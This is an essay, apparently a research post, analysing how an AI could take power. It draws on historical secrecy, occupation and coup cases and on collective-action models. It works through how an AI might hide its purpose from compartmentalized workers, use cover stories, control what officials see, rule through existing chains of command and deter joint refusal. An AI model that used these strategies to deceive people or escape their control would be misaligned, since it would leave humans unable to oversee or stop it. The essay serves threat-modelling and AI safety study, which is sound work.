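A project can have a large workforce but few people who know its purpose. Suppose it has 10,000 workers and each manager can follow the work of ten people. It needs 1,000 supervisors, 100 managers above them, 10 above those, and one director. The supervisors may know no more than the workers do, but the 11 people at the top would probably have to understand the purpose. An AI that could keep track of all 10,000 tasks by itself might not need even those 11.

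### The Manhattan Project

The American project to build the atomic bomb employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944. The historian Alex Wellerstein estimates in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) that about half a million people had worked on it by August 1945, or one in every 250 Americans.

The second figure is so much higher because people kept leaving. Construction at Hanford, the site in Washington state that made plutonium, lost an average of 20 percent of its workers each month, and three resigned for every one who was fired. At that rate, the number who left every five months equaled the size of the workforce. Those who resigned gave reasons such as illness, another job or bad working conditions. The project continued because workers left at different times and managers replaced them.

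Hardly any of these workers knew about the bomb. The Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight* tells how Bill Wilcox asked at his job interview what he would be working on at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium. The interviewer would say only that it was secret. Many of the operators were young women just out of high school. They watched dials on machines called calutrons without knowing that the machines were separating the rare kind of uranium that can fuel a bomb from the common kind.

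According to Time's *Atomic Age*, workers heard in general terms that the project was extremely urgent, but few knew what made it extraordinary. During a world war, this was enough to keep most people from asking more. In peacetime, a private company's staff would probably find the same answer suspicious, so an AI running the company would need a better cover story.

Nobody knows exactly how many people understood the purpose of the Manhattan Project. In 1945 *Life* magazine estimated that a few dozen people knew its full meaning and that perhaps a thousand more knew it involved atoms. That estimate seems too low. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) cites an estimate that 6,000 to 10,000 scientists took part, a third to a half of them at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Some of these scientists may not have known the purpose. But even if 10,000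 people knew it, they were only 2 percent of everyone who had worked on the project.

### What leaked

Manhattan Project investigators handled more than 1,500 cases in which secret information reached unauthorized people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most of these leaks seem to have been accidental, and some cases turned out not to be leaks. In 1943, for example, several Protestant ministers in the South alarmed investigators by preaching about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235. The ministers had got the idea from a harmless pamphlet that a Bible college in Chicago had handed out.

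A more serious leak came in March 1944, when a columnist named John Raper wrote about Los Alamos in the Cleveland Press after a vacation in New Mexico. Wellerstein (2013) reprints the article in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*. Raper named the place, identified the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as its head, and mentioned reports of huge explosions. But he didn't know what the laboratory was making. Local people had told him it might be poison gas, or a beam that could stop the engines of German planes.

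General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, made sure nobody followed up the story. He also considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties. Germany and Japan seem to have made little use of the article, and Wellerstein thinks the project stayed secret partly through luck.

People can also know that something is going on and do nothing about it. The director of a school that had stood at Los Alamos told the army that everyone in Santa Fe knew about some sort of scientific project at the site, but had lost interest after several months of learning nothing more. The History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* quotes Wellerstein as saying that the army's work on an atomic weapon was something of an "open secret" in Washington.

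The Soviet Union learned far more than any newspaper did. Ord cites a Soviet estimate that its spies obtained about 10,000 typewritten pages on the bomb. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on a very detailed description of the bomb's design. Security officers at Los Alamos listened to phone calls and read people's mail, but according to Wellerstein's *Why spy?* (2015), they didn't catch a single spy there.

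Through its spies, Stalin's government knew much more about the bomb than the operators at Oak Ridge did. A leak gives workers leverage only if it reaches them, and the spies had no reason to tell the operators anything.

### The Glomar Explorer

The CIA used a much more elaborate cover story for a ship called the Hughes Glomar Explorer. A Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles had sunk in the Pacific in 1968, and the CIA wanted to raise it from about three miles down. The public story was that the billionaire Howard Hughes, who was already famous for being secretive, was going to mine lumps of metal ore from the seabed. This explained nearly everything a shipbuilder or a passing sailor might notice, because a mining ship would also have to lower heavy equipment to the ocean floor.

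The crew members who did the lifting in the summer of 1974 knew the cover story was false, since they could see that they were raising a submarine. They recovered only part of it because the rest broke off and sank.

The secret began to come out after thieves broke into one of Hughes's Los Angeles offices in June 1974. Officials feared that the thieves had taken a document about the project, and more people learned the secret during the investigation. The Los Angeles Times published a story about it in February 1975. The CIA had been planning a second attempt to raise the submarine, but gave it up.

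### What secrecy costs

In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman describes how keeping workers ignorant nearly caused a disaster at Oak Ridge. The army wanted to keep what Los Alamos knew at Los Alamos. It sent Oak Ridge instructions for measuring how much uranium-235 was in its samples, but the staff there never got the measurements right. Eventually the physicist Emilio Segrè went to see what was wrong. He saw workers wheeling around a tank of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle enriched uranium the same way.

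The army knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed, and thought the plant would be safe because it would never hold that much. But it didn't know that a chain reaction needs far less uranium in water, and that such a reaction could kill people nearby with radiation. When Feynman inspected the plant, he found another danger that Segrè had missed. Many boxes of uranium were stored in two rooms on either side of the same wall.

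A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that the staff couldn't follow the rules without understanding how they worked. The colonel thought for five minutes and let him explain. The engineers then began making their own calculations and redesigning the plant.

The staff at Oak Ridge needed to know how uranium behaves, but they did not need to know what it was for. An AI could explain the science to its engineers fully and honestly while lying about the project's purpose, although a good engineer who knew enough of the science might guess the real purpose.

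Feynman also recalled that the army chose clever young men with engineering ability and sent them to Los Alamos to run calculations on IBM machines. Nobody told them what the numbers meant, and they finished only three problems in nine months. Feynman took charge of them and got permission to tell them what they were doing. They were delighted to learn that they were helping to fight the war. They started working at night without supervision and inventing better methods, and they finished nine problems in three months.

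Feynman thought that telling the workers the purpose had made all the difference, but other things had changed too. Their previous leader had been so absorbed in playing with the machines that he stopped supervising anyone, and Feynman's group also started running two or three problems through the machines at once. The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Nine problems in three months is nine times the old rate, but Feynman also quotes a colleague who put the new rate at nearly two problems a month, or about six times the old one. Knowing the purpose probably helped a good deal, but we can't tell how much.

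Workers may do more routine jobs just as well without knowing the purpose. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer who oversaw Oak Ridge, recalled a contest between the calutron operators and the scientists who had developed the machines. The operators produced more uranium, because the scientists kept stopping to investigate every small movement of the dials. An AI might therefore lose little by hiding the purpose from its machine operators, but a lot by hiding it from people whose job was to solve problems.

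### How long secrets last

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes built a simple model of how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to show that a huge scientific hoax, such as a faked moon landing, would soon come out. He assumed that each participant who knows the secret has the same small chance, p, of exposing it in any year, deliberately or by accident, and that a single leak is enough to end the secrecy.

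If N people know the secret, the chance that none of them leaks it in a given year is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one leak is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as the yearly rate at which the secret fails, so the chance that it has come out after t years is

L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N]).

This formula applies when the number of people who know the secret stays the same. Grimes also published a version for groups that shrink as their members die, but it mistakenly allowed the chance that the secret had already come out to fall over time. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a reader's comment on the journal's website, compared this to dead patients coming back to life. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed the problem by adding up the failure rate over the whole period instead of using only the rate at the end. This did not affect the formula for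 a constant number of people or his estimate of p.

Grimes estimated the leak rate, p, from three secrets that insiders had exposed. One was PRISM, the NSA's program for spying on internet users. Another was the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. The third was the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50 percent chance of coming out by the time it did. For PRISM, he used figures of 30,000 people and six years, which give a rate of 4.09 leaks per million people per year. He chose this estimate, the lowest of the three, to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt.

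If all of the roughly 125,000 people on the Manhattan Project at its peak had known its purpose, the yearly failure rate would have been about 0.40, and the chance of exposure within three years about 70 percent. If only 100 people had known, the yearly rate would have been about 0.0004, and the chance of exposure within three years about 0.12 percent. The project could have had just as many workers in both cases, because people who don't know the secret don't count toward N.

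The results are very different with the highest of Grimes's three estimates, 245 per million people per year, which comes from the FBI case.

| Knowing participants | Chance of exposure in three years, lowest leak rate | Chance of exposure in three years, highest leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 11% | 94% |
| 125,000 | 70% | 95% |

### Problems with the leak rate

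The model's biggest weakness is that its leak rate comes from only three cases, and the highest estimate is 60 times the lowest. Martin Robbins, another reader who commented on the paper, said that nobody could derive a general figure from so little data.

All three secrets also came out, and Grimes could not include secrets that nobody has exposed, so his leak rate might be too high. But it might be too low, because he counted many people who probably knew nothing. His figure of 30,000 for PRISM is the NSA's entire staff. If only 300 of them had known about the program, the same method would give a leak rate 100 times higher. Grimes thinks the true rate for most conspiracies is well above the one he used.

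The Manhattan Project also suggests a higher rate. Ord names five people on the project who passed secrets to the Soviet Union. If 10,000 people knew the purpose for three years, that is one betrayal per 6,000 people per year, about 40 times Grimes's leak rate. If fewer people knew, the rate was higher still. But these leaks went to a government that also kept them secret, and Grimes was interested in leaks that make a secret public.

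The formula also doesn't work well for very large groups, because its yearly failure rate can never go above 1, however many people know. If everyone on Earth were in on a secret, the formula would give it a 37 percent chance of lasting a year. The error is smaller for smaller groups. For 125,000 people, the formula gives a 70 percent chance of a leak within three years, while calculating directly from the chance that nobody leaks gives 78 percent.

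Grimes used the same leak rate in a study of pandemic conspiracy theories, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021). The model is most useful for comparing a secret that many people know with one that few people know, and much less useful for predicting how long a particular secret will last.

### An AI that joins the parts itself

If an AI split up the work and fitted the results together, there might be no knowing participants at all. The chance of exposure under Grimes's formula would then be zero, however long the project went on. The formula covers only leaks by people who already know the secret, so somebody could still find out another way, but the AI could avoid a leak like Fuchs's.

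Investigators might discover an AI's plans even if no worker leaked them, because the plans would have to exist somewhere in a computer. If the AI needed help from other AI systems, one of them might also report it.

Human workers might also become knowing participants by working out the secret. Suppose 1 percent of an AI's million workers, or 10,000 people, realize what they are really doing. If they all realized at the start, the chance of exposure within three years would be 11 percent at Grimes's lowest leak rate and 94 percent at his highest. If the number instead rose steadily from zero to 10,000 over the three years, the corrected formula gives about 6 percent and 85 percent.

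The higher rate seems more realistic for these people. Participants in a human conspiracy have usually agreed to keep quiet, and may go to prison if it comes out. Someone who discovers that they have been helping a hostile AI has made no such agreement and has a strong reason to tell others. According to the Manhattan Project's official history, people kept its secrets largely out of patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers. An AI could exploit these feelings only while its workers thought they were serving their country. But a worker who had guessed the truth might have no proof, and the engineers at Crypto AG had suspicions for a long time without exposing anything.

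### What workers can work out

The guesses about Los Alamos suggest that people often notice a secret project without identifying its purpose. People nearby could hear explosions but couldn't tell from the sound whether the scientists were making ordinary weapons or something new. Workers on an AI's project might likewise realize that their employer was hiding something but conclude that it was avoiding taxes or protecting a trade secret.

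Some people do dangerous work without knowing who wants it done. Russian intelligence services have recruited people online for sabotage in Europe, and police have caught many of them. Some knew or guessed that they were working for Russia, while others said they had no idea. We can't tell from these cases how often recruits know who employs them, because defendants have a good reason to claim ignorance. We also can't tell what share of recruits get caught, because nobody knows how many the police have missed. But arresting a recruit may do little harm to an employer the recruit can't identify.

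Skilled workers are harder to deceive because they need to know more to do their jobs. Feynman's group could improve their methods partly because they knew that a higher pressure meant a more powerful explosion. If an AI had told them they were designing an engine, they might have worked just as hard for a while, but people who understand the numbers well enough to find a better way of calculating them may also notice that no engine would produce them. The AI would have to choose between giving them too little information to do the job well and giving them enough to discover the lie.

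The AI could avoid this choice if the work also had an honest purpose. A company that builds robots to stock warehouses doesn't need to mislead its engineers about what the robots can do. If an AI later uses the robots to seize power, nobody will have leaked the plan, because the engineers built what they thought they were building. The AI would need to compartmentalize only work that would alarm people if they saw all of it, such as making a biological weapon. An AI that could take over without such work would have much less to hide.

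### What outsiders can see

People outside a project can notice what it buys and where it builds. Before Feynman and his colleagues left Princeton for Los Alamos, they were told not to buy train tickets at the small local station, because so many people going to New Mexico might look suspicious. Feynman assumed that everyone else would obey, so he bought his there. The clerk said, "Oh, so all this stuff is for you!" He meant the crates of equipment that the physicists had been sending to Albuquerque for weeks.

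Attempts to hide something can reveal it. Ord describes how, when the names of leading physicists and chemists began to disappear from scientific journals, the Soviets realized that the United States was working on an atomic bomb. Three days before the war ended, the American government published a report on the project. It then removed a sentence about a problem with nuclear reactors from the second edition. The Soviets compared the two editions line by line and learned from the removal that the problem was important.

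A large project is easier to hide inside something larger. The Manhattan Project cost nearly $2 billion, but Ord calculates that this equaled only nine days of American war spending. An AI could similarly hide a factory among the many data centers that companies are already building.

But the Manhattan Project had the government's help, so it could hide its budget, tell Congress very little and ask newspapers not to print stories about it. According to Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?*, Oak Ridge had 75,000 residents by the end of the war and did not appear on maps. An AI working through private companies would have to deal with banks, tax inspectors, electricity suppliers and local officials, any of whom might ask what a building was for. They would be a serious obstacle to a secret weapons factory, but would have little reason to object to an ordinary data center with the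 right paperwork.

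## Rule through existing governments and firms

An AI would face much less risk from tax inspectors and local officials if it controlled the government that employed them. It would also need to rely less on bribes and secret projects, because governments and large firms can already get huge numbers of people to carry out a few people's decisions.

### The chain of command

Suppose the board of an electricity company decides to supply a new data center. The chief executive approves a budget, a manager draws up a schedule, a supervisor assigns the crews, and a line worker connects a cable. She checks that the job came from her supervisor and looks like her normal work. The supervisor checked much the same things about the manager's schedule, and only the board considered whether the data center was a good idea.

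Whoever controls the board's decision therefore also gets the line worker's labor, without having to persuade her of anything. An AI in that position could leave the payroll, work schedules and disciplinary rules unchanged. This is why Weber thought an occupying army only had to replace the top officials.

A chain of command works best for routine orders. A line worker would probably question an instruction to cut power to a hospital, and officials who dislike an order can ignore it, as Frederick the Great's officials did. But people may keep obeying even a ruler they all dislike.

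### Obedience without support

The economist Kaushik Basu's *One Kind of Power* (1986) shows that a hated ruler may hardly need to punish anyone to be obeyed, because people can fear one another instead of the ruler.

In Basu's account, people are disloyal if they refuse to cooperate with the ruler, or if they keep dealing with someone who is disloyal. Suppose refusing would be worth $50 to a worker, the ruler would fine her $10 for it, and being shunned by everyone she knew would cost her $200. If the fine were the only penalty, she would refuse and come out $40 ahead. But if she expects everyone else to stay loyal, she expects them to shun her for refusing, which would leave her $160 worse off. So she obeys, and everyone else reasons the same way. Even without the fine, she would lose $150 by refusing.

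Even people who hate the ruler would shun somebody for defying him, because dealing with her would make them disloyal too, and then others would shun them. Basu shows this with a small economy in which each person owns one good and needs all the others.

In a simple example, a baker, a weaver and a fuel seller each have four units of what they make. A person's well-being is the amounts of bread, cloth and fuel they consume, multiplied together. If the three trade freely, each gets 4/3 of a unit of every good, for a well-being of about 2.4. If a king takes one unit from each of them and does nothing in return, they have three units each to trade, so each gets one unit of every good and a well-being of 1. The baker hands over his unit because he expects that nobody would trade with him if he refused. He would then have four units of bread but no cloth or fuel, so his well-being would be zero.

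The baker was right to expect the others to shun him. If the weaver traded with him, she would expect the fuel seller to stop trading with her, and without fuel her well-being would be zero. It would also be zero if she shunned the baker, because she would have no bread. Since she gains nothing by helping him, even the slightest punishment from the king is enough to deter her. Yet all three would be better off without the king.

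Basu assumes that lacking any one good is as bad as having nothing, which makes shunning as harmful as possible. Real dissidents often have some savings and a few loyal friends to fall back on. Basu also considers a country with two provinces whose people want different goods and so never need to trade with each other. In one equilibrium, the inner province pays the king and the outer province refuses. People in the inner province pay because the people they trade with pay, even if they like the king no better than people in the outer province do and care less about his favor.

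Workers' obedience to an AI would therefore not show that they supported it. People who could find jobs, food and companionship outside the institutions it controlled would be the most likely to refuse to obey.

### The greengrocer

Basu takes his political example from the Czech writer Václav Havel, who described life under communism in a 1978 essay. The manager of a fruit and vegetable shop puts up a sign among the onions and carrots that reads "Workers of the world, unite!" He doesn't care whether workers unite, but headquarters sent him the sign along with the vegetables, and somebody might accuse him of disloyalty if he didn't display it.

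His superiors would then harass him because they could get into trouble for leaving him alone, even though they don't believe in the slogan either. Havel thought this was true all the way up to the head of state, so that everyone was both a victim and a supporter of the system.

Basu concluded that a dictatorship could exist without a dictator, though he left open whether Havel had described Eastern Europe accurately. If Basu is right, a dictatorship doesn't need a human ruler either. An AI that took over a government would inherit what its staff already expected of one another. A technician who suspected that an AI was in charge might still report a colleague for stopping work, because failing to report him would be an offense.

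Such a system depends on people believing that others will obey, so it could collapse quickly if they came to believe that others were about to stop. They would all gain by refusing together, but somebody has to go first, and Basu points out that the system can also treat anyone who tries to organize a joint refusal as disloyal.

### Threats through other people

Large firms can pressure people in a related way. Basu imagines a landlord who offers a laborer a job on bad terms. If the laborer could refuse and still buy food from the local merchant, he would be left with the equivalent of $10 a day. Economists usually assume that the landlord must offer him at least that much.

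But the landlord could also refuse to deal with any merchant who sells to the laborer. If the merchant makes $30 a day from the landlord and $5 from the laborer, he will drop the laborer. If the laborer then refuses the landlord's job, he will have only $2 a day, so the landlord can offer him $2. The laborer accepts, and is $8 a day worse off than if the landlord had never existed.

An AI that controlled a big company could similarly threaten to stop buying from any firm that hired people who had walked out. Nobody in those firms would have to approve of the AI. It might not even have to announce the threat, since a reputation for vindictiveness can make such a threat well known, as Basu points out. But people might not believe the threat, because the company would lose a supplier by carrying it out. Basu accepts that threats in general have this problem, though he notes that people do make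 them in real life.

### What Germany got out of France

Conquerors have often ruled by keeping the defeated country's institutions running. After France's defeat in 1940, the armistice required the French government, which soon moved to Vichy, to order its officials in the occupied zone to obey the German military. Most officials stayed in their jobs. About 100,000 French police continued to work under the Vichy government, according to Yad Vashem's *French Police*. They cooperated with the Germans and in July 1942 helped round up thousands of Jews.

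The Germans needed few people of their own to keep order in occupied France. In March 1942 they had about 21,000 officials and police dedicated to this, according to Chemins de mémoire's *The services of German repression in Occupied France*, and their commanders often complained of staff shortages. Twenty groups of about a hundred people each carried out the main investigations of the Resistance. Each group included at most 45 police officers, so at most 900 covered three-fifths of France.

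The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor* describes how France at first paid Germany 400 million francs a day in "occupation costs", more than the Germans could spend. By 1943 the charge was 500 million a day. Germany also took 92 percent of France's oil and drafted 649,000 civilians as workers. Together with French prisoners of war, they made up about a tenth of the French labor force.

*How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2008) describes occupied France's payments to Germany as one of the largest international transfers in history. An earlier version, *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, estimated that paying for the occupation required a 16 percent cut in consumption for twenty years.

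Most of the French had not become Nazis. White writes in *The long shadow of Vichy* that most officials and members of the public thought Germany had won and that Berlin would now be the center of Europe. Vichy's leaders expected Britain to surrender too. This fits Basu's theory fairly well, since people who think a regime is permanent have little reason to risk defying it. Resistance grew after the German defeat at Stalingrad in early 1943, when the occupation no longer looked permanent.

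### Liberman on occupied economies

The political scientist Peter Liberman concluded in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that ruthless conquerors could exploit modern industrial societies very profitably. Many people had thought such societies would be too troublesome to exploit. Liberman compared the German occupations of both world wars with the Japanese empire, Soviet rule over Eastern Europe, and the French and Belgian occupation of Germany's Ruhr region in the 1920s.

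*Vassals can be good for you* (Times Higher Education, 1996), a critical review by Alex Danchev, summarizes Liberman's book. Liberman estimated that an unwilling conquered country was worth about half as much economically as a committed ally. Western Europeans contributed far more per person to the German war economy than Poles, Ukrainians or Russians did, partly because Western economies were more productive, but also because Western Europeans seemed willing to collaborate indefinitely. Liberman wrote that without the Allies, and with a German army that stayed loyal and brutal, "occupied Europe might still be working for the Nazis today".

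Hitler had a different model for the East, British rule in India. Gerhard Hirschfeld explains in *Hitler's War Aims* that Hitler admired how Britain controlled 400 million Indians with fewer than 250,000 men, and expected Germany to do the same in Russia. But his comparison left out the Indian soldiers, police and clerks who did most of the work of British rule. Hirschfeld adds that Hitler distrusted even the foreign fascists who wanted to help him, and gave them no real share of power. An AI that cared only about results would not have this prejudice.

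Danchev objects that Liberman defines profit too narrowly. Germany and Japan extracted wealth from the countries they conquered, but their conquests also provoked stronger countries into destroying them. An AI that controlled only one government would face the same danger. If it controlled every major government, no outside power would be left to stop it.

### The conquest of Mexico

The Germans began ruling through French officials only after defeating the French army, whereas Hernán Cortés used local institutions in Mexico to win the war itself. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, treated this as a precedent for an AI takeover. He argued that a small force with only a moderate advantage in technology and cunning can conquer a large region, even if it starts out knowing very little about the place.

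Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The city-state of Tlaxcala fought him at first, then joined him because it was an old enemy of the Aztecs. Spanish accounts say that Cortés then took the Aztec emperor, Moctezuma, prisoner in the Aztec capital and governed through him for several months. In 1520, after the Spaniards had massacred people at a festival, the city's inhabitants stopped listening to Moctezuma and drove Cortés out. He came back with tens of thousands of local allies, and the city fell in 1521. Smallpox had killed many of its defenders, though it struck Cortés's allies as well.

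The Spaniards' alliance with the Tlaxcalans lasted longer than the authority of Moctezuma, their captive emperor. Moctezuma could rule only while his people accepted his orders, and they found another leader when they saw how the Spaniards were using him. The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to fight and probably thought they were using the Spaniards. An AI might likewise do better by helping one political faction or country against another than by secretly controlling a single leader.

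### Rulers with armies of their own

Cortés and the Germans had soldiers, and an AI in 2026 has none. This is the most important difference between conquest and an AI takeover, because Liberman found that exploitation worked only for conquerors willing to use brutal force, while those who held back faced massive popular opposition. French police did much of the Germans' work, but they knew that about 100,000 Germans were in the occupied zone at the end of 1941 and that Germany had a far larger army elsewhere.

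Until robots can fight, an AI would have to rely on human soldiers and police, who also work within a chain of command. It might get them to obey in the same way as everyone else, but if they began to doubt one another's loyalty, it would have no outside force to hold the system together, whereas the Germans occupying Europe in the Second World War could send another division.

But everyone in France could see the country was occupied. If an AI ruled through a government that people still regarded as their own, it would provoke less opposition and need less force. The examples from conquest are therefore most useful for judging how well institutions keep running under new control. They are a poor guide to what would happen if an AI had no army and people found out it was in control.

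### Does needing people keep institutions on their side?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the need for human workers has helped protect people up to now. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve human interests reasonably well partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without human labor and thought. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep them healthy and productive, whether or not its leaders care about them.

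Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will remove both protections by doing the work itself, even if no AI ever tries to seize power. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) similarly argues that democracy depends partly on social classes needing one another, and that elites who could get everything they wanted from AI and robots would have no reason to pay for public education or a basic income.

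If they are right, an AI that seized power while it still needed people would have to look after them to some extent, keeping technicians fed, trained and fairly healthy. Workers would spend their wages on things they liked, so shops and farms would carry on much as before. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70 percent of the American economy. The AI could leave most of that alone and still have vast resources to direct.

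But being needed has never been enough to put people in charge. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies that depended on human labor also seized property, took away rights and committed genocide. They say only that such societies eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Carvalho says that capital and labor have always depended on each other, yet democracy was rare for most of history. So dependence has probably set a minimum standard of treatment and given people a chance to win more through unions, elections and revolts. If an AI took away those opportunities, people would be left with only the minimum.

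### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is mainly about people who use AI to seize power. In a podcast interview about the report, AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that would-be dictators today have to rely on many other people, some of whom have moral standards. A would-be dictator therefore needs a plausible justification for each step and can't ask for some things at all. A president who wanted the American military to help overthrow the Constitution would probably get very little help.

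AI could replace those people. Davidson's most extreme example is robot soldiers. He says current law might allow them to be programmed to follow any order from the head of state. He also describes a military coup in Ghana whose leaders handed back power because so much of society was unhappy with how they governed. They couldn't run the country well without people's cooperation, but a government with sufficiently powerful AI might be able to.

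Cases in which people removed rulers who needed them are better evidence for the argument from dependence than the general point that rulers need workers. This happened in Ghana, and in 1920 German workers and officials helped defeat the Kapp Putsch, an attempted coup, by refusing to work for it. Neither regime, though, could hide that it had seized power.

Davidson also explains how a coup can succeed when most soldiers oppose it. He draws on the book *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers mainly want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to make victory look certain. They capture a radio station and announce that the generals are with them, or call the generals together, tell them everyone has agreed, and wait to see if anyone objects. If nobody does, each general concludes that the others support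 the coup. Davidson thinks a tenth of the military could be enough if the rest stood aside.

An AI that depended on power stations would need their staff to keep working, and couldn't manage if nine-tenths of them stood aside. But most civilians stay out of trouble during a coup by going to work as usual, so their caution would help the AI as much as the caution of soldiers who stand aside helps the plotters.

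Staff who are needed but obedient therefore limit what a ruler can order, and only indirectly limit who rules. Suppose 95 percent of an electricity company's employees would follow any normal instruction, but only 5 percent would help to arrest members of a legislature. An AI that wanted electricity could rule them without difficulty. If it had to arrest its opponents, it would be in serious trouble unless it could find other people to do it or avoid the need for arrests.

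### Advising, deciding and controlling information

An AI can influence an institution without being in charge of it. Suppose a government is deciding whether to close a power station. An AI that advises the energy minister can recommend closing it, and the minister can say no. An AI with delegated authority can close the station itself, unless someone overrules it. An AI that controls what the minister sees can report that the station has failed a safety inspection, and the minister will probably close it, believing the decision was entirely her own.

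A minister can dismiss an adviser and, at least in principle, take back authority she has delegated. But she can't deal with an AI that controls her information until she discovers the problem. That AI could therefore be the hardest to remove, even though it has the least formal power. It would also be able to use the whole chain of command, because the minister's staff would be obeying a real minister.

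An AI might gain authority over a government by giving it advice that seemed helpful. Carvalho retells an episode of the animated series *Love, Death & Robots* in which a superintelligent yogurt gives the American government a plan for paying off the national debt and warns that the government must follow it exactly. The government doesn't, the economy collapses, and the yogurt, which had foreseen all this, demands supreme power in return for a rescue. Carvalho thinks the yogurt better represents a human elite enriched by AI, but the story fits either case.

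Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to gain control by a more ordinary route, through competition between firms. Firms that let AI make decisions about investment and suppliers will act faster than those that require human approval, and may drive them out of business. There may also be too many decisions for anyone to check closely. Executives at firms that rely on AI could keep their titles and salaries while deciding less each year.

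As of 2026, there is strong evidence that AI can be an influential adviser. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, it changed people's minds more than elite debaters did. Software with delegated authority also directs warehouse staff and sets the pay of individual drivers. AI agents that hire people on their own account still seem rare, judging by the listings on RentAHuman. These powers are small compared with running a ministry, and people can still take them away.

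Evidence for the third kind of control is much weaker. No publicly known AI decides what a head of government gets to see. In the closest experiment, by Velez and colleagues, covert persuasion had little effect. But participants could read the news and talk to their friends, while a minister who asks whether a power station is safe may have only one report to rely on.

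## Why workers may fail to stop together

Workers may know that a hostile AI is giving their orders and all want to stop it, but keep working because each has to decide alone. Economists distinguish two such collective action problems. In the free-rider problem, everyone gains from a halt whether or not they take part. In the assurance problem, each person would take part if they were sure that enough others would.

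Suppose again that a plant with 100 technicians halts if at least 40 refuse to work, and that each technician who refuses loses $3 in pay. A halt is worth $10 to every technician in the free-rider problem, but only to those who refused in the assurance problem.

| How many others refuse | Free-rider problem | Assurance problem |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Work: $0. Refuse: −$3 | Work: $0. Refuse: −$3 |
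| Exactly 39 | Work: $0. Refuse: $7 | Work: $0. Refuse: $7 |
| 60 | Work: $10. Refuse: $7 | Work: $0. Refuse: $7 |

In the assurance problem, a technician should refuse if she thinks there is more than a 30 percent chance that at least 39 others will. In the free-rider problem, she should refuse only if she thinks there is more than a 30 percent chance that exactly 39 others will, and it is hard to believe that this exact number would be so likely in a group of 100 people.

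### Free riders

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a large group won't organize just because all its members would benefit, even if they agree completely on what they want and how to get it. All the workers get the higher wages that a strike wins, but each striker normally gives up their whole income until the employer settles.

Olson thought that even unselfish people had no reason to contribute to a large group's shared goal, because one person's effort makes no noticeable difference. He compared it to holding back a flood with a pail. The comparison is less convincing when a certain number of refusals would stop the work. Suppose a technician has a one-in-a-million chance of being the person whose refusal causes a halt, and a halt would spare eight billion people harm worth $100 each. Her refusal then does $800,000 worth of good on average,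 which is probably far more than she would lose. So free riding is mainly a problem among people who care mostly about themselves, or who think their own refusal has almost no chance of mattering.

Social pressure can turn a free-rider problem into an assurance problem. If technicians who worked through a successful refusal lost more than $3 worth of their colleagues' goodwill, they would do better to join it. Olson thought such pressure worked mainly in groups small enough that members knew one another. This may help explain why American unions began in small workplaces, such as printing shops, and were slow to reach huge steel and car factories. Technicians at one data center could perhaps shame each other into refusing, but a technician in Ohio can put little pressure on one in Singapore.

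Olson found that large national unions survived mainly by making membership compulsory. In 1805, for example, the New York shoemakers' society barred its members from working for anyone who employed non-members. But workers must organize before they can enforce such a rule, so an AI could avoid it by keeping unions from forming.

### When talking helps

Talking does more to solve the assurance problem than the free-rider problem. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) discusses two players who each have some private information about whether acting together would pay off. If each gains from the other's action only when he acts too, they can tell each other the truth and act together whenever it is worthwhile. But if each gains from the other's action whether or not he acts himself, each wants to persuade the other to act even when he plans to do nothing, so neither can fully trust what the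 other says.

Technicians who would all be proud to have joined a successful refusal could learn a lot from talking frankly with each other. But if they mainly hoped that someone else would take the risk, they would have reason to exaggerate how weak the AI was and how ready they were to act.

### A model of joint refusal

Even honest workers may be unable to speak to everyone whose help they need. Economists study this situation with global games, models where people decide whether to act together and each sees the facts slightly differently. *Regime Change Global Games with Heterogeneous Players and Continuous Actions* (Guimarães and Morris, 2005) describes a simple version that fits a refusal to work.

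Work stops if at least a share r of the workers refuse to continue. Each refuser gains 1 if work stops and loses c whether or not it does, while anyone who keeps working gets 0. The loss c is between 0 and 1, so at c = 0.2 a refuser loses a fifth of what they would gain from work stopping.

If everybody knows r, and knows that everybody else knows it, the model allows two outcomes whenever r is between 0 and 1. Either everyone refuses and each gets 1 − c, or nobody refuses, because anyone who did so alone would lose c. The model doesn't determine which will happen.

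Now suppose each worker has only a private estimate of r that is slightly off. This small change leads to a single prediction.

1. A worker refuses if the chance of success is greater than c.
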